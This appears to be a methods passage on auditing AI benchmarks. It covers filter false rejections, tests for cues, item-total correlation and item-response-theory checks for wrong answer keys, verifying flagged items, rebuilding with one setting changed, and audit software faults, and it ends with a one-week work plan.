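Reviewing accepted items can't replace the rest of an audit, because it doesn't show whether the filters rejected sound items. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 429 questions for agents that search for information. Three annotators reviewed 100 items that had passed the automatic filters and found 94 usable, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 98%. This is good evidence of how many accepted items are faulty, but the paper acknowledges that the review "does not measure false rejections or the recall of the filtering pipeline". One of the filters drops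 a question if a model can't answer it from the correct documents. This removes questions with missing evidence, but it may also remove sound questions that are too hard for that model.

### Testing for cues

The basic test for cues is to withhold a necessary part of each item, such as the premise or the question, and check whether a model still does better than chance. Yao and colleagues use a similar test to drop questions that a strong model can answer without any documents. This removes questions the model can answer from memorised facts as well as those it can answer from cues.

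The result depends on which model is tested. A classifier trained on some of the items and tested on the rest can pick up any regularity in the dataset, if near-duplicates are kept on the same side of the split. A ready-made model can also use general knowledge or memorised answers. A result close to chance applies only to the models tested, because a stronger model may still find cues, as BERT did in SWAG.

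Sample size matters too. With 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, guessing gives 50% with a margin of error of 4.4 points, so a score of 53% is no evidence of a cue.

A safety prompt is often a single sentence with no part to withhold. The auditor can instead try to predict the labels from a feature that should be irrelevant, such as the prompt's length or a tag from a template. Demirkiran and Ernstberger make this the first level of a three-level audit. At the second level, the auditor checks whether a system's decisions correlate with the feature, and at the third, whether changing only that feature changes the decisions.

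| Level | Finding | What the auditor may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple rule predicts the labels | A model could score well by using the cue | Whether any model does |
| 2 | A system's decisions go along with the cue | The cue is worth testing on this system | Whether the cue or something related to it causes the decisions |
| 3 | Changing only the cue changes the decisions | This system reacts to this edit | Whether the cue is legitimate evidence, and whether other systems react |

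At the first level, the auditor should also test the rule on a source or domain that wasn't used to make it. In AgentDojo-Traj, a lookup table of tool names did badly on a new domain. By contrast, Demirkiran and Ernstberger trained a classifier on short character sequences from the commands in LinuxArena, and it separated attacks from honest runs with an AUC of at least 0.90 in each of ten environments it hadn't trained on. The differences between attacks and honest runs in LinuxArena are therefore present throughout the collection.

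The second level is the easiest to misread, because records with and without a cue usually differ in other ways. Comparing records that share the suspected cue helps, such as the identical tool calls with opposite labels in AgentHarm-Traj. TS-Guard gave these calls an average risk score of 0.92 where the label was unsafe and 0.41 where it was safe, so its scores don't depend on the tool call alone.

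The third level needs controls, because many systems give different answers to the same input. Suppose a guard blocks a borderline step half the time, whatever the wording. If the auditor makes one call before an edit and one after it, the two decisions will differ half the time even though the edit has no effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore made three calls for each version and calculated the average change in the share of blocked steps, in which random changes cancel out. They interleaved calls for the original and edited versions, in case the service changed during the experiment, and added a placebo edit that altered only the spacing of the data. Their edits clearly changed one guard's decisions but hardly affected another's, even though that guard had also blocked steps with the cue more often.

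An edit must also leave the correct label unchanged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger intended this but didn't have independent readers check it. Before attributing a changed result to a cue, the auditor should have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the edits check that both versions have the same correct label.

### Using models' answers to find faulty items

Reading every item is the surest way to find faults, but few teams can do it for thousands of specialist questions. Auditors can use statistics from educational testing to find the most suspicious items and read those first. The simplest is the *item-total correlation*, the correlation between models' results on one item and their total scores. An invented example with five models shows how it works.

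| Total score | Sound item | Key matches a common mistake | Key matches nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | right | "wrong" | "wrong" |
| 80 | right | "wrong" | "wrong" |
| 70 | right | "wrong" | "wrong" |
| 60 | wrong | "right" | "wrong" |
| 50 | wrong | "right" | "wrong" |
| Correlation | 0.87 | −0.87 | undefined |

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the average score captures everything that matters about a model's ability, a sound item shouldn't correlate negatively with that score, because a more able model is more likely to get each item right. The same assumption implies that no two sound items should correlate negatively, which gives two further statistics for auditing items.

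The paper tested all three statistics on the answers of 90 models to 997 questions from GSM8K. An earlier human review had found 88 of these questions invalid (8.8%, although the paper elsewhere gives about 5%). The statistics found invalid questions faster than simple measures of disagreement between models did, but none found all 88, and they flagged different questions. An expert who read the flagged questions found 16 invalid ones that the earlier review had missed.

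Truong and colleagues then had experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. Up to 84% of these questions were invalid, depending on the benchmark. Construction tools had caused some of the faults. In ThaiExam, software that reads text from images had turned the Thai numeral seven into a three, so none of the options was correct. In some MMLU questions, the builders had cut five options to four and dropped the right one. Some prompts in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench break off because they were too long.

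Another AIR-Bench prompt tests whether models write negative stereotypes. It asks in heavy slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and did better.

The statistics can't distinguish a faulty item from a fault in the harness. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, and grading was the problem in 93% of those. For example, the grader rejected $7.00 when the answer key was 7. Such faults can matter a great deal when most models score close to the maximum. According to Stanford AI Lab, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and the second-highest afterwards.

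A sound item can also have a negative correlation if it tests a skill that otherwise strong models lack. Models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more elaborate method. *Item response theory* describes each item by a curve, which gives the chance P that a model of ability θ matches the key:

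P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. They fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models match the key less often, which suggests the key is wrong.

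A test of this method used 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and 114 models. Of the 200 items ranked most suspicious using the curves, 95% had a wrong label, compared with 88% when items were ranked by a simple correlation. Both rankings reached 98% in the top 100, so an auditor who can read only 100 items gains nothing from the curves.

These percentages are probably too high. Land and Bikel decided which labels were wrong by having GPT-5.4 summarise the judgements of several strong models. Both the search and the check therefore rely on strong models being right, and if those models share a mistake, a correct label would be counted as wrong.

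Land and Bikel found that benchmark construction was the most common source of the errors they examined by hand. Some builders, for example, had used an older model to choose the better of two answers. In one item, the model chose an answer stating that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Land and Bikel attribute this choice to the model's bias toward long answers.

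Wrong labels can also help detect contamination, because a model has little reason to agree with them unless it has learned them. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

All these methods miss some faults. An item that every model fails has no correlation, as in the last column of the example. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which nearly all the models gave the same answer and examined the unanimous failures separately. Difficulty filters produce many items that every model fails. Expert review of these items is especially important in benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam, because the statistics are least useful for them. Items that look normal can also contain errors. Of the 874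 items that the curves flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable label, compared with 3% of the rest. But there were about 18,000 other items, so that 3% is around 550 items, not far short of the roughly 700 that the method found.

### Checking the flagged items

Flagged questions still need checking, because their answer keys may be correct. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer that differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources, such as official vulnerability records.

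| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key was wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key was right (false alarm) | 653 | 65.4% |
| The key and the models' answer were both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Two people reviewed 50 of these decisions and confirmed 46. The 23.8% covers only questions that the models had disputed, so it is not the benchmarks' error rate. Nearly 70% of the flags also came from one benchmark, AthenaBench.

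The share of real errors may be lower than the 95% Land and Bikel found for several reasons. The cybersecurity team gave every model one vote, whereas Land and Bikel took the models' ability into account and looked only at the most suspicious items. When they ranked items by plain disagreement instead, the share in the top 200 fell to 73.5%. The cybersecurity team also checked the labels against outside sources rather than other models' assessments, and many models may make the same mistake about a technical standard.

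If the team had deleted every flagged question without checking, it would have lost more than two sound questions for each faulty one. The audit itself would have excluded only questions that most models get wrong, which would have raised scores.

Reviewers may also find fault too easily if they know a question is under suspicion or see a confident answer from a strong model. To reduce this bias, an auditor can mix flagged items with random ones and conceal which are which. The random items also provide an estimate of the errors among unflagged items. Yao and colleagues hid the pipeline's explanations from their annotators, so the annotators had to find the reason for each label themselves. Reviewers also need an "uncertain" option, which HLE-Verified used for 689 questions.

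### Rebuilding with one setting changed

An auditor can also test the pipeline as a whole by changing one setting, rebuilding the benchmark, and comparing the models' scores and rankings. How much work this takes depends on the setting. In their work on harnesses, Berriche and colleagues distinguish *re-scoring*, which applies a different rule to stored responses, from *re-generation*, which requires new responses.

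Changing the duplicate threshold or the moderation model affects only which items are in the benchmark. If the models being tested have already answered all the candidate items, the auditor just has to recalculate the scores. Changing the truncation rule or the rewriting model alters the items' text, so the models being tested have to answer again.

Re-scoring the same responses under a different rule gives the clearest results, because any difference in score must come from the rule. On RedSage-Bench, the cybersecurity model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when each whole response had to match the answer key, and 80.0% when the same responses only had to begin with the right answer.

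Regenerating responses can have equally large effects. The CyberMetric paper specifies that models choose their words with some randomness, but the released script makes them always choose the most probable one. Primus-Merged scored 57.2% with the settings in the paper and 17.2% with those in the script. Because new responses can also differ by chance, an auditor should first repeat the run with nothing changed. The same applies to a pipeline that draws items at random or has a language model rewrite them.

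To judge a change in the models' ranking, the auditor can count the pairs of models that swap places and compare that count with the counts for random subsets of the same size, as Li did for SWE-bench Lite and other subsets. Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that depend on two settings. For example, a stricter duplicate threshold may have little effect when applied before the step that simplifies code but a large effect when applied after it.

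Outsiders often can't rebuild a benchmark. Berriche and colleagues checked nine harness settings for each of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation. Li recommends that builders keep records of their selection decisions, the versions of their inputs and every model's result on every item.

### How audits fail

Audit software can produce wrong numbers without any error message. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe the mistakes they made while auditing five safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and XSTest, with two small open models. They edited 200 items from each benchmark in three ways: some edits changed the format, some changed the wording but not the meaning, and some changed the feature the benchmark is about. In most benchmarks, the last kind should affect a model's answers far more than the other two.

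One of the format edits was meant to change the style of the option labels, but it never reached the models because the program that built the scoring prompts didn't read the field with the new style. On TruthfulQA and BBQ (a test of social bias), every "edited" prompt was identical to the original. The team had fixed this problem in an older program and checked the edits there, where almost all of them worked. Anyone who read only the results would have concluded that the format makes no difference.

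Another fault was that the software that extracted answers from Qwen 2.5's TruthfulQA responses could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. Some edits changed the style of the responses and therefore how many the software could read, which accounted for part of the edits' apparent effect.

A repair then introduced a new fault. For ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, the team switched to comparing the probabilities of two answer words, but the program retrieved only the 50 most probable words. For most items, neither answer word was among them, so the program chose the more common label by default. As a result, format and wording edits had exactly zero effect. Li and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the stored probabilities.

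Correct numbers can also mislead. On BBQ, Qwen's answers didn't change when edits replaced one social group with another. Both a fair model and one that ignores the question should behave this way, and Qwen scored 34% on a test where guessing gives 33%. On CrowS-Pairs, another bias test, the program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so Mistral's score of 99% wrongly looked like near-perfect fairness.

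The team turned these lessons into six checks. For example, they require that fewer than 20% of edits leave the prompt unchanged and that the extractor can read at least 95% of answers. The first limit is loose, because a benchmark in which 19% of the edits do nothing would pass but would measure a real effect of 10 points as 8.1.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks. None could have, because the team had proposed two of the checks but not yet implemented them, so the result is not evidence about the benchmarks. The study is also a single case, and other audits may fail in other ways. But six of its seven documented faults were already in the team's older code, and some had produced numbers that looked publishable.

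Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of every fault they find. The log should record how they found each fault, which results it affected, the numbers before and after the repair, and whether an earlier repair had caused it. Each repair should come with a test that fails on the old code. An auditor can also plant a few known faults, such as ten wrong keys, and see how many the audit finds, though this only tests for faults the auditor has thought of.

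### An order of work for a small budget

An auditor with about a week should start with the checks that could invalidate all the others:

1. Read 20 items exactly as the model receives them, together with the raw responses and the answers that the software extracted. This takes an hour or two and can expose cut-off prompts, unreadable answers and edits that did nothing.
2. Write down the claim that the score is meant to support, then list what each construction step removed. If the builders published a rule and the source pool is available, check whether the rule reproduces the release.
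3. Score a few trivial strategies, such as always refusing or always choosing the longest option, and run one test with part of each item withheld.
4. Rank the items by their correlation with the total score, using published results if possible. Give an expert the 50 worst items mixed with 50 random ones, and include some that every model failed.
5. Read 100 rejects from the step that removed the most items because of their content. At two minutes each, this takes less than four hours.
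6. Use the remaining time to rebuild the benchmark with one setting changed, starting with the setting behind the worst problem so far. If the rejected items are unavailable, report the size of the exclusion as unknown, not as zero.
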